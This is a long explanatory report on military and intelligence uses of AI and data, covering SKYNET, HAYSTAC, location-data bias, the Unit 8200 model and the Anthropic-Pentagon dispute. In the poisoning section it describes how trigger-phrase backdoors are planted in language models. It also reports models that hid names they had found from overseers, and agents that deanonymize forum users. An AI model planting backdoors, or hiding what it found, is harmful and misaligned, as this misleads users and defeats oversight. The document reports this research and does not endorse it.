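The NSA knew of only seven phones that belonged to couriers. Its first method averaged the measures for those phones into a single profile and looked for other phones close to it. The results table in the ACLU's copy of *SKYNET courier detection via machine learning* shows that the software had to wrongly flag at least 20 per cent of everyone else to catch half the couriers.

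The second method was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, each sorting phones by a series of yes-or-no questions. Engineers trained the forest on six of the seven couriers' phones and 100,000 random Pakistani phones, then checked whether it could find the seventh. They repeated this until each courier's phone had been left out once. At a setting that missed half the couriers, the forest wrongly flagged 0.18 per cent of the other phones.

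To get more examples, the NSA searched its archive of intelligence reports for the word "courier" and an internal code. From those reports, it kept the mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding them to the training data cut the false-alarm rate to 0.008 per cent.

That rate is tiny, but NSA ran its classifiers on 55 million phones:

55,000,000 × 0.00008 = 4,400 wrong flags

NSA did not estimate in the slides how many couriers there were. If there were 100 and the software missed half, it would correctly flag 50 phones. The share of flags that were right would then be

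50 ÷ (50 + 4,400) ≈ 1.1 per cent

or one phone in 89. The answer depends heavily on the assumed number of couriers:

| Real couriers | Flags that are right at a 0.008% false-alarm rate | Flags that are right at a 0.18% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.005% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | 10.2% | 0.5% |

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* used the 0.18 per cent rate to estimate about 99,000 false positives, which is why published figures for SKYNET differ so much.

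The lower rate is also uncertain because it is based on only eight wrong flags among the 100,000 phones NSA tested. Chance could easily have produced five or twelve, which would change the estimate of wrong flags among all 55 million phones to 2,750 or 6,600. The miss rate is based on only seven couriers.

Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* reports that the data scientist Patrick Ball called the NSA's methods "ridiculously optimistic" because of a flaw in how it trained the algorithm. The slides mention 100,000 random phones in both training and testing but do not make clear whether these were different phones. If they were the same, the algorithm had already learned that those phones were not targets, and the true false-alarm rate would be higher.

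Some of the extra examples may not be couriers' numbers, because a phone number in a report that contains the word "courier" might belong to a courier's brother or to someone an analyst had ruled out. NSA then kept only the numbers whose travel was interesting, which partly built in the pattern that the software later found. After NSA added these numbers, the software also ranked the known couriers slightly lower on average.

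To check the full list, NSA counted how many of the 500 highest-scoring phones it was already targeting for surveillance. It found 21, while a random choice would have produced fewer than one. The software was therefore finding phones that interested NSA, but their owners were not necessarily couriers. Among phones that had travelled to both Peshawar and Lahore, NSA thought the highest-scoring one probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. The slide listed his employer next to his number in the US government's database of suspected terrorists. A reporter who covers militants travels to see some of the same people that couriers do, and phone records may not show the difference.

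A defender of SKYNET could argue that it was a way of producing leads. If there were 100 couriers, an analyst picking phones at random would find one in every 550,000, so finding one in every 89 would be far better. This argument works if a flag leads only to a careful check by a person, but not if it leads to an arrest or a missile strike. Privacy International's title links the program to killings, but the slides mention only surveillance and do not connect any score to a strike. They also do not show whether the NSA later improved the software or abandoned it.

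### HAYSTAC and normal movement

SKYNET's engineers had very few examples of what they were looking for. A system can instead learn what ordinary movement looks like and flag departures from it. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ODNI's research agency, is funding work on this approach through its Hidden Activity Signal and Trajectory Anomaly Characterization (HAYSTAC) program. ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023) describes the program as a way to model how populations move around the world and raise alerts about worrying anomalies.

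IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025), a two-page summary, describes a contest between research teams. The teams build a simulated population whose members commute, shop and visit friends. Some teams insert particular activities into the simulation, and others try to find them. By the end of the 44-month programme, IARPA wants systems that detect 80 per cent of the anomalous activity, and systems that generate movement so ordinary that detectors catch only 10 per cent of it. The second ability could help an agency hide its own officers' movements, though IARPA doesn't mention that use.

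As with SKYNET, even a low false-alarm rate could make most of HAYSTAC's alerts wrong. Suppose 100 people in a city of a million are doing something an agency wants to know about, and the system finds 80 of them. For at least half its alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag at most 80 of the other 999,900 people. This is a false-alarm rate of 0.008 per cent, the best NSA reported for SKYNET. In its summary, IARPA mentions false alarms as a measure of success but sets no target for them.

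The summary's diagram of inputs lists GPS, in-road sensors, maps, population statistics and "other", without showing whose GPS records these are or whether anyone bought them. The published research is more detailed and suggests that the data mostly describe simulated people. *NUMOSIM* (Stanford, Adari and colleagues, 2024) describes a public test dataset that Novateur Research Solutions, one of the programme's two main contractors, worked on with university researchers. The dataset covers eight weeks in the lives of 200,000 invented residents of Los Angeles.

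To simulate people's movements, the researchers trained a model on 180,000 samples from the 2017 National Household Travel Survey, in which Americans described their days. The model uses details about a person and the rest of their household to generate a schedule, such as home until 8.30, work from 9 to 5, then home. Schedules can include 16 types of activity, among them health care and religion. Other software assigns each activity to a real building and calculates the travel times. The researchers then alter some of the schedules, for example by having someone start visiting an unfamiliar place at the same hour each week, and test competing detectors on finding the changes.

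The method does not require brokered data, although Stanford and colleagues note that it can also use sparse mobility data when available. They planned to add Cairo next. A model trained only on an American survey would have learned little about a normal Friday there, so extending the method abroad increases the incentive to use real movement data.

*Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (Bavikadi, Aditya and colleagues, 2024) describes another HAYSTAC system, trained on trajectories from a government system. The paper doesn't specify whether the people in those trajectories were real. The software analyzes two weeks of one person's movements, derives rules about what would be unusual for that person, and generates new movements that break as few of the rules as possible. In most government tests against nine detectors, the probability of detecting the generated movements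 was below the target of 0.40.

The rules can treat ordinary behaviour as abnormal. One marks it as anomalous for someone who works at a hazardous industrial site to go straight to a crowded place such as a theatre, which could describe a bomber or a refinery worker going to see a play. Another gives a high score to a person who visits a barn or shed after a school. Two weeks is a short time to learn anyone's habits, and rules drawn from that period would flag people who go on holiday, start a new job or care for a sick parent.

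IARPA presents the work as partly about privacy. According to its summary, characterising normal movement will separate anomalous movement from movement that "maintains an expectation of privacy". That standard is strange because it seems to give people with unusual lives less privacy than their neighbours. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court did not make Fourth Amendment protection depend on how typical a person's movements were.

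### Whom location data leaves out

App data sold by brokers is an obvious way to learn how real people move. Transport and public health researchers use the same kind of data and have measured whom it covers, because their results depend on that.

*Understanding the bias of mobile location data across spatial scales* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2024) compared five years of US data from the company SafeGraph with official population figures. The data covered 7.5 per cent of the population on average, with monthly coverage ranging from 4.5 to 14.5 per cent. Phone counts matched population well across counties but much less well across neighbourhoods. For most groups, the typical error was within about 5 per cent in either direction. Hispanic people, poorer households and people with less education were generally underrepresented.

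In the median state, the data also went from overrepresenting Black residents by 8.8 per cent in 2018 to underrepresenting them by 7.1 per cent in 2022. An agency that used the 2018 figures to correct its 2022 training data would have made the underrepresentation worse. Li and colleagues assumed that the phones in a neighbourhood belonged to a representative mix of its residents, so they could not detect bias within neighbourhoods. *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* (2020) avoided this problem by comparing SafeGraph's counts at polling places with records of who had voted. It reports that the data systematically underrepresented older people and minorities.

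A phone can appear in a location file that shows little of where it went. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Location-Based Service (LBS) Data Quality Metrics and Effects on Mobility Inference*, examined 25 million phone-days of records from the Boston area. They counted a day as nearly complete if the phone appeared in at least 40 of the 48 half-hours, left no gap longer than 40 minutes and produced at least 300 records. Only 1.1 per cent of days met this test. About 31 per cent met a much looser one, which required 20 records spread over ten half-hours. The four rows that traced 7F3A's Thursday from house to base to clinic would fail both tests.

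In Boston, the data included 9.3 per cent of residents in mostly white areas and 5.8 per cent in mostly Black ones, but 1.55 per cent of days from the mostly Black areas were nearly complete, compared with 1.12 per cent from the mostly white ones. Wu and colleagues suggest that people in some communities manage app permissions more carefully. If they are right, a model would be trained on data from more people in white neighbourhoods, but on slightly more complete data for each person in Black neighbourhoods.

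Studies of location data in the United States may be a poor guide to bias in the places where the military says it mostly uses such data. *One country, multiple portraits* (Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues, 2026) compared data from Veraset, which combines locations from many apps, with the census in all 2,478 Mexican municipalities. Veraset's data was concentrated in larger, richer and better-connected places. It covered an estimated share of residents more than twice as high in a town with ten times the population of another. Facebook's location data was far more even, so the bias depends on the provider.

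Analysts can correct some of this by giving underrepresented phones more weight. In *Behavioral calibration of mobile-phone GPS data for population-representative analyses*, Girardini, Kan and colleagues (2026) did so for about 760,000 phone users in Phoenix, Boston and New York, matching them to both the census and a survey of how people spend their days. This brought the phone data about 10 per cent closer to the survey on a standard measure of the difference between datasets, so most of the mismatch remained.

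Suppose that many residents of a poor district work nights and travel by bus, but few of them appear in an anomaly detector's training file. The model gives their movements a low probability because it was trained on few similar days, so it flags them more often. People who appear in no file are safer from the system than people who appear in it rarely, because an agency cannot flag a phone that its data does not include. Gaps in the records add to the errors, because a detector may treat an app that stopped reporting as a phone that someone switched off.

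### Faces

Researchers have documented the origins of face datasets better than those of movement data. IARPA's Janus programme, which began in 2014, funded work on recognising faces in everyday photographs, whatever the angle or lighting. One of its test collections, IJB-C, contains images of 3,531 people gathered from the web under Creative Commons licences. Photographers grant those licences, and the people in the pictures usually have no say in the decision.

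These collections affected how systems were judged. In 2018, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that almost 80 per cent of the people in IJB-A, an earlier Janus test set, had lighter skin. A system could do well on such a test while often misidentifying people with darker skin.

In 2012 and 2013, a team at the University of Colorado Colorado Springs photographed more than 1,700 students and passers-by through a long lens from an office window, without telling them. Its funders included IARPA, the Office of Naval Research and Special Operations Command. The team wanted pictures of faces like those a distant surveillance camera would capture, and it offered them to other researchers as a face recognition challenge. It took the collection offline in 2019.

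In 2014, researchers at Duke University used eight cameras to film more than 2,000 people walking across campus, in work partly funded by the US Army Research Office. Engineers around the world used the footage to train software that follows a person from one camera to the next, mainly by clothing and build. Duke withdrew the footage in June 2019, after the *Financial Times* reported on who was using such datasets. The university said the researchers had broken the terms of their ethics approval by filming outdoors and putting the footage online without restrictions. Other researchers kept using copies they had already downloaded, and the withdrawal did not change the models already trained on the footage.

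### Intercepted conversations

In March 2025 the Guardian reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military surveillance agency, had trained a language model on large volumes of Palestinians' private phone calls and text messages intercepted in the occupied territories (*Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data*, republished by the Irish Examiner). A former military intelligence technologist, who said he had overseen the project, had partly revealed it in a public talk. An Israeli military spokesperson declined to answer the Guardian's questions.

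The reports differ on how far the work had gone. The Guardian wrote that Unit 8200 had used the material to build a powerful tool. Its partner, +972 Magazine, described a model still in development in *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, and said the training material amounted to millions of conversations. Neither report shows that the model was in use.

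Such data is attractive largely because it contains spoken dialect. Most written Arabic on the web is in the standard form used in newspapers and books, which is quite different from how people speak at home. According to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation, the unit trained the model on Palestinian and Lebanese speech to build a chatbot that could answer questions about the people the unit monitors. Intercepted calls supply more of that speech than anyone could gather by asking for consent.

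A model needs many conversations to learn the dialect, but it does not need to memorize who held them. It does need a particular man's records to answer questions about him, and retrieving those records from a database would be more reliable than relying on the model to have memorized them during training. The investigation's evidence of training on the conversations is stronger than its evidence of how the chatbot would find facts about individuals, such as a man in Hebron.

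Errors are likely to matter more here than in a commercial chatbot. A model can misclassify sarcasm as intent or produce a confident summary of something nobody said. +972 warned that the tool could speed up incrimination and arrest, and Palestinians in the occupied territories have little means of finding out what a model has generated about them, let alone correcting it.

Later reporting concerned a storage system, which is easy to confuse with the language model. Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft Azure allegedly enables indiscriminate mass surveillance of the Palestinian population* carries an account of a cloud system that keeps recordings of Palestinians' mobile calls for officers to play back. Three Unit 8200 sources said the system had helped to prepare airstrikes. Their statements are evidence about the use of the recordings themselves, and the account does not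 attribute the strikes to the language model.

### Poisoned web pages

An agency that intercepts calls knows roughly where its training data came from, but anyone can write a web page, including an adversary who hopes a model will learn from it. Researchers call this tactic poisoning. One form plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain phrase, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal it.

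Researchers had usually assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would mean an enormous number of pages. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and the largest saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then several hundred words of gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it encountered the trigger phrase and then produce nonsense.

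The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger would make it obey harmful requests it otherwise refused.

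In the Army's imagined dataset of two million forum posts, 250 posts would be about one in 8,000. A Russian intelligence officer who suspected that Americans were copying the forum could write that many in a few weeks. Removing duplicates would not catch them if each was different. However, the experiment does not show that the attack would do much military damage. Gibberish is crude and easy to notice, and a subtler effect, such as misreporting a unit's location, might take more examples. In a related test, continued training on clean text weakened a backdoor. The trigger must also appear in what analysts later give the model, which an adversary can arrange most easily if the model reads the adversary's own messages.

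Purchased data may be open to a similar attack. A company that takes part in advertising auctions could send out false locations for invented phones, and a broker might pass these on with the real records. Souly and colleagues tested only text, so their results don't show how many invented phones it would take to mislead a model of movement.

### Personal data in commercial models

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue that militaries should avoid commercial AI models trained on personal information. Their paper, *Mind the Gap*, comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Developers scrape some of this information and buy some from brokers. Because they cannot reliably remove it from the models, the paper argues, the models connect data collected for advertising to military surveillance and the choice of targets. Adversaries can use the same models,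 so they pose a danger to both sides.

Khlaaf and her colleagues also criticise the rules governments were discussing in 2024, which focused on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and on the computing power used in training. A model could fall below the computing threshold and still help an army find people. The researchers propose excluding personal data from the training of foundation models and perhaps separating military systems from commercial ones altogether.

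The weakest part of the argument is the link between personal data in a model's weights and targeting. Its proponents' main examples of harm are Israeli systems, including Lavender and Gospel, which they acknowledge are not foundation models. Another example, a proposal to use an image generator to help Pentagon computers recognise battlefields, does not depend on anyone's personal information. An army trying to find a person would also do better with that person's current phone location, which a broker may sell, than with whatever a chatbot has memorised.

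A supporter of commercial models could add that separation would force agencies to build weaker models of their own, perhaps on intercepted or purchased data, which might be worse for privacy. It would also be hard to define which personal data to remove, since removing every name would leave a model without basic facts such as who governs Russia.

Khlaaf and her colleagues criticized the 2024 order on bulk data for not covering AI models, but the Justice Department's later final rule does cover some. The poisoning experiments also seem to strengthen their warning about new ways to attack military systems. Researchers have since measured whether a commercial model's weights hold enough information about ordinary people to help identify them, which was harder to judge in 2024.

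### Naming people from what they write

Location records can identify people even without names. In one well-known study, four points in place and time were enough to single out 95 per cent of the people in a mobile phone dataset. Identifying people from written text used to be harder because somebody had to read it and follow up the clues, but language models can now do both.

The first test used interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025. Anthropic had removed some identifying details from the 125 interviews with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, had a model pick out the 24 of these that mentioned published work. A second model searched the web for publications that matched each description. Li checked its most confident answers by hand and judged six of the 24 to be correct. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than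 50 cents.

*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, had a model summarise each person's comments, and asked an AI agent with web access to name the person. The agent named 226 (67 per cent) correctly and 25 incorrectly. On the scientists' interviews, the agent correctly identified an estimated nine of the 33 people it tried.

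Lermen and colleagues warn that the forum users they studied are easier to identify than most, because people who link their accounts to their real names are not trying to hide. Their attack cost between one and four dollars a person. If the Army's two million forum posts came from 50,000 accounts, attacking every account would cost between $50,000 and $200,000, which is trivial for a military budget. At the error rate on Hacker News, about one name in ten would be wrong. The rate would probably be worse on a forum where most users leave no public trace, because the agent would have more chances to settle on the wrong person, a form of the rare-target problem that SKYNET had.

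Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, separated what a model finds online from what it already knows. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had described themselves publicly on Reddit, so they could check every answer. The best five of their fifteen set-ups named between 47 and 48 per cent of the people. Without web access, three models with downloadable weights named between 15 and 28 per cent.

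That second result bears directly on the AI Now argument, because a military could install such a model on a classified network with no internet connection and still use it to identify who wrote some anonymous text. But the people in the test had all made themselves known online, and the models may have learned about them from the same Reddit posts that the researchers used. The rate was much lower for real interviews. Wen and Li tried to identify the participants in all 1,250 of Anthropic's published interviews and could verify matches for 43, or 3.4 per cent.

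They also tested defences on a sample of interviews whose speakers at least one model had identified. After the names of people, places and organisations were masked, at least one model could still identify the speaker in 85 per cent of them. This supports the Brennan Center's warning that masking names is a weak safeguard against language models.

Telling the model to respect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75 to 22 per cent. But in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already found the name during its search. An overseer who read only the answers would conclude that the model had not identified anyone. To find out what it had looked up, the overseer would need a log of its searches, which an agency would have to keep.

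## Limits set by AI contracts and presidential policy

An instruction to respect privacy is one way to stop a model from naming people. The company that supplies the model can go further by limiting the model's use in its contract. For example, the contract might let analysts use the model to translate intercepted Russian messages but forbid them to run it on bulk records of Americans' movements. This limit matters because no statute clearly stops an agency from buying those records, and the courts have not settled whether the Constitution does.

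A supplier's term covers only its own model. Analysts could still search the records with a broker's software or switch to another company's model.

Suppliers can reinforce a contract by screening prompts with software or by training the model to refuse some requests. Military customers may get weaker versions of these safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a version called Claude Gov to national security agencies. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Claude Gov's screening software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. The ruling came out of a dispute over two lines in Anthropic's terms.

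### The demand for any lawful use

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms for defence work allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Defense Department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal. The department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

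Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the company's reasons in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also objected that a limit to lawful uses would still allow some domestic surveillance, because American law permits it, as The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) reports.

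In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale". He argued that the law had not caught up with AI, but did not claim that the purchases were illegal.

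Michael set out the department's case in a 2 March memorandum. He objected that Anthropic's terms would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law" and that the company wanted an approval role in operations. He later said that, at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had required the department to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already told the department that the company had no objection to that use. The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), "We will not let ANY company dictate the terms".

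Michael also said publicly that the department does not conduct unlawful domestic surveillance, with or without AI. Anthropic's objection was about surveillance that the law allows, which his statement did not address.

### Bulk data on Americans

The talks reportedly failed over purchased data. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* summarises accounts in the *New York Times* and the *Atlantic*. According to the *Times*, Michael wanted permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data on Americans, including locations and browsing histories. Anthropic offered to let the NSA use Claude on classified material collected under FISA, but wanted a binding guarantee that the commercial data would be off limits, which the department refused.

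Amodei gave a similar account in a staff memo that later leaked. According to the version in TechYes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal* (2026), he wrote that the department had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". *Anthropic resumes $200 million US Defense Department contract talks* (Çıtak, 2026) also traces the breakdown to that clause.

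These accounts rest on anonymous sources and one party's version of events, and the judge's summary of the negotiations mentions mass surveillance but not purchased data. A post that Michael later deleted gives the accounts some support. In it, he accused Anthropic of trying to keep government employees out of public databases and of wanting to "make new law", according to the Copyright Alliance's *Late Night Post Could Reflect AI's Ebbing Fortunes in the Administration*. The two sides seem to have agreed that the argument was partly about data anyone can get, though they described it differently. The reported disagreement was only about collecting and analysing the data, not about training a model on it.

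### The designation and the lawsuits

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of its models. If it refused, he said, the department would either label the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to supply the government. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced the supply chain risk designation, demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose", and told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

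The department relied on two procurement laws, one from 2010 and one from 2018. The 2010 law defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Challenges under the two laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition. The department had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Anthropic had also presented uncontradicted evidence that it could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on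 a contract. Lin set aside the designation and the order to contractors, but noted that the department remained free to choose its suppliers.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the 2018 law. The majority found that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority also found that the department had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because Anthropic supported AI regulation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

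The rulings conflict partly because the judges stressed different risks. Lin looked closely at whether Anthropic could interfere with a model the department was already running. Katsas was also concerned about what the company might build into a model beforehand. A supplier that trains a model to refuse to profile private citizens can limit its use without later access.

Both cases remain open. The government's appeal from an earlier order by Lin was still before the Ninth Circuit in October, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear its other case, according to the Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has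 reversed its own panels in three major cases on executive power since 2018. Meanwhile, the department can keep Claude out of its systems. Neither case depends on whether the military may run AI on purchased data about Americans.

### What OpenAI agreed

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department on 27 February, hours after the break with Anthropic. The company published extracts in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). They allow the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" and forbid "unconstrained monitoring" of the private information of US persons.

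The ban did not cover public information. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* noted that this would include location, browsing and financial data from brokers. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the military may use public information only for authorised national security missions. The defence intelligence rules require broadly the same thing, which is a weak restriction on the use of purchased data.

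On 2 March the two sides added two sentences. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said they were meant to make the protection of Americans clear, "including around commercially acquired information" (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). How much the sentences protect Americans depends on their exact wording.

The promise begins with the words "Consistent with applicable laws, including the Fourth Amendment" and goes on to list two statutes. A government lawyer could argue that it therefore prohibits only what the law already prohibits, which would make it nearly worthless for purchased data. A good reply is that the addition ends by explicitly mentioning such data, and this mention would have very little effect under the lawyer's reading.

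Under the added contract language, the AI system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons and nationals. If an analyst asks the model to follow phone 7F3A, knowing that it belongs to someone in Virginia, the use is intentional. If the analyst instead has the model study supply routes in the file of 10 million phones, the model also processes the 400,000 phones that have been in the United States, but the analyst did not set out to watch them. Tech Policy Press warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could greatly reduce the value of the addition for this reason. If the model flagged 7F3A as unusual during the supply-route study and the analyst looked further, the surveillance would arguably become intentional.

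The extracts also don't define "domestic surveillance", so it is unclear whether the term covers an American living in Germany. A foreign student in Virginia would ordinarily get no protection, because she is neither a US person nor a national.

The second sentence, "The Department understands this limitation to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", explains the first and adds no separate duty. It still has some force, because the department would find it hard to argue later that it had understood the limit differently.

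The words "including through the procurement or use of commercially acquired personal or identifiable information" close the gap that Axios identified. They cover both buying data and using it, so the department could not defend the surveillance of an American by showing that it had bought the records lawfully. A lawyer might still make the weak argument that rows labelled only with an advertising ID are not identifiable. The phrase does not mention posts that an agency copies from the web without paying, so those would have to fall under the general words.

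OpenAI also reports a separate assurance that defence intelligence agencies "like the NSA" will not use its services without a new agreement. This assurance appears in OpenAI's description of the deal but not in the clauses it published. It would presumably cover DIA as well, and so both of the best-documented buyers of Americans' data, but not Special Operations Command.

The company also says the contract ties its limits to the surveillance laws as they stood at signing, so later changes to those laws cannot loosen them. The extracts only partly support this. They cite a dated version of the department's directive on autonomous weapons, but they refer to the surveillance laws by name and to "applicable" law, wording that could include later amendments.

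### Other suppliers, training and enforcement

xAI and Google do not appear to have published contract clauses comparable to OpenAI's. Fortune (2026) reported in February that xAI, which makes Grok, had accepted use for all lawful purposes and agreed to some classified use. Google also held a contract and was supplying the department's new internal network. Hegseth's January order applied to every AI contract, so later agreements with any supplier probably contain the any-lawful-use provision, which would allow the department to analyse purchased data wherever the purchase and the analysis were legal.

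None of the published clauses mentions training a model on purchased data. OpenAI's addition is about tracking, surveillance and monitoring, and fine-tuning a model on ten million location histories does not involve following any particular person. The phrase Anthropic refused to delete concerned analysis. A court might extend either one to training meant to produce a surveillance tool, but neither clearly covers it.

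A supplier may have more control over training in practice than its contract suggests. OpenAI provides its models only through the cloud and controls their safeguards, so the department's engineers would probably need its help to fine-tune one. They could fine-tune a model whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama, on their own classified computers without Meta knowing.

Anthropic's limits for defence work were purely contractual, and it could not see the department's prompts, so it could not have observed a breach of its terms directly. OpenAI says it can check compliance independently, using classifiers (programs that sort prompts and answers by type) and its own security-cleared staff. A classifier might well catch a request to track a named American, but it would have more trouble recognising that an unlabelled table of coordinates came from a data broker.

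The remedy OpenAI names for a breach is to end the contract. It would then lose the revenue, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors. The people whose records the department analysed would ordinarily have no right to enforce the contract, because they are not parties to it.

### Memorandum 11

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which replaced President Biden's AI memorandum in June 2026, also changes the terms on which agencies deal with suppliers. A framework issued with the Biden memorandum had barred national security agencies from some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights.

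The new text has broader and less specific language on civil liberties. The White House directs national security agencies not to develop or use AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or "conduct unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Including development is useful because OpenAI's clauses do not clearly cover the building of a model. But the surveillance ban applies only to activities that are unauthorized or already illegal, so an agency can still train on data that it bought lawfully and may lawfully use. Commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance, and the memorandum creates no right that anyone else can enforce in court.

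The section on reliability is more likely to affect contracts. Agencies must ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that American personnel depend on for their missions. As far as the law permits, agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown a pattern of conduct inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This instruction includes subcontractors. Agencies can grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires them, and must report each one to the White House.

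The memorandum does not order agencies to drop every supplier that restricts use. A contract clause does not give a company the ability to switch anything off, so on a literal reading even Anthropic's old terms would pass. OpenAI's classifiers are harder to reconcile with the memorandum if they can block a prompt during an operation. An official who applied the text strictly could thus accept a limit that exists only in the contract and object to one that the supplier can enforce. In practice, a supplier deciding whether to insist on a limit would also consider what happened to Anthropic.

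The memorandum gave the White House budget office and the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security policy for the government's most sensitive networks, until 3 September 2026 to issue a policy on governing AI in those systems. It does not require them to publish the policy, so outsiders might not know whether they met the deadline. It also does not direct them to address purchased data or training. Under the memorandum, the policy should follow the budget office's 2025 rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. Those rules require agencies to assess whether the data behind a high-impact system suits its purpose. Purchased location data could pass that assessment even if critics think the agency should never have bought it.

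### Who should set the limits

The government's supporters argue that elected officials, and the people they appoint, should decide how the military uses AI. Katsas wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the Washington case, argued that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it does not intend sabotage. Amodei is not an elected official, and a military that used five suppliers might have to work under five sets of rules.

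This argument is strong against a supplier that wants to approve individual operations, as Michael says Anthropic proposed. It is weaker against a general limit that a company states before signing, because the department can decline the offer and buy elsewhere. It also equates the executive with the whole elected government. The House voted in 2024 to stop intelligence agencies from buying Americans' data without a warrant, but Congress has neither enacted that ban nor approved the practice.

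Defenders of Anthropic's position argue that contracts can protect people while the law lags behind. In a brief supporting the company, the civil liberties groups ACLU and CDT (2026) described how much data the department and other agencies collect and what AI could do with it. By contrast, Sarah Shoker, who formerly led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that Anthropic's demands largely match existing American law, The Decoder reports. She explains the department's refusal partly as a show of strength, since accepting the terms would have set a precedent for later negotiations. Her claim about the law is plausible for autonomous weapons, on which the department already has a directive, but mistaken for purchased data, because Anthropic was asking for a protection that the law does not clearly provide.

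Shoker also shows why contracts are a poor substitute for a statute. She says that the leading AI companies keep their rules on military use vague to give their leaders flexibility. OpenAI banned military use when she joined in 2021 and had softened the ban by 2024. A supplier's limit can disappear when its managers change their minds, and the public may never see the contract clause that sets it. An act of Congress would bind every supplier and agency, and the President could not rescind it by memorandum.

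## What inspectors general and other overseers have examined

AI suppliers often cannot tell what data an agency runs through their models, so checking how it uses purchased records falls mainly to people inside government.

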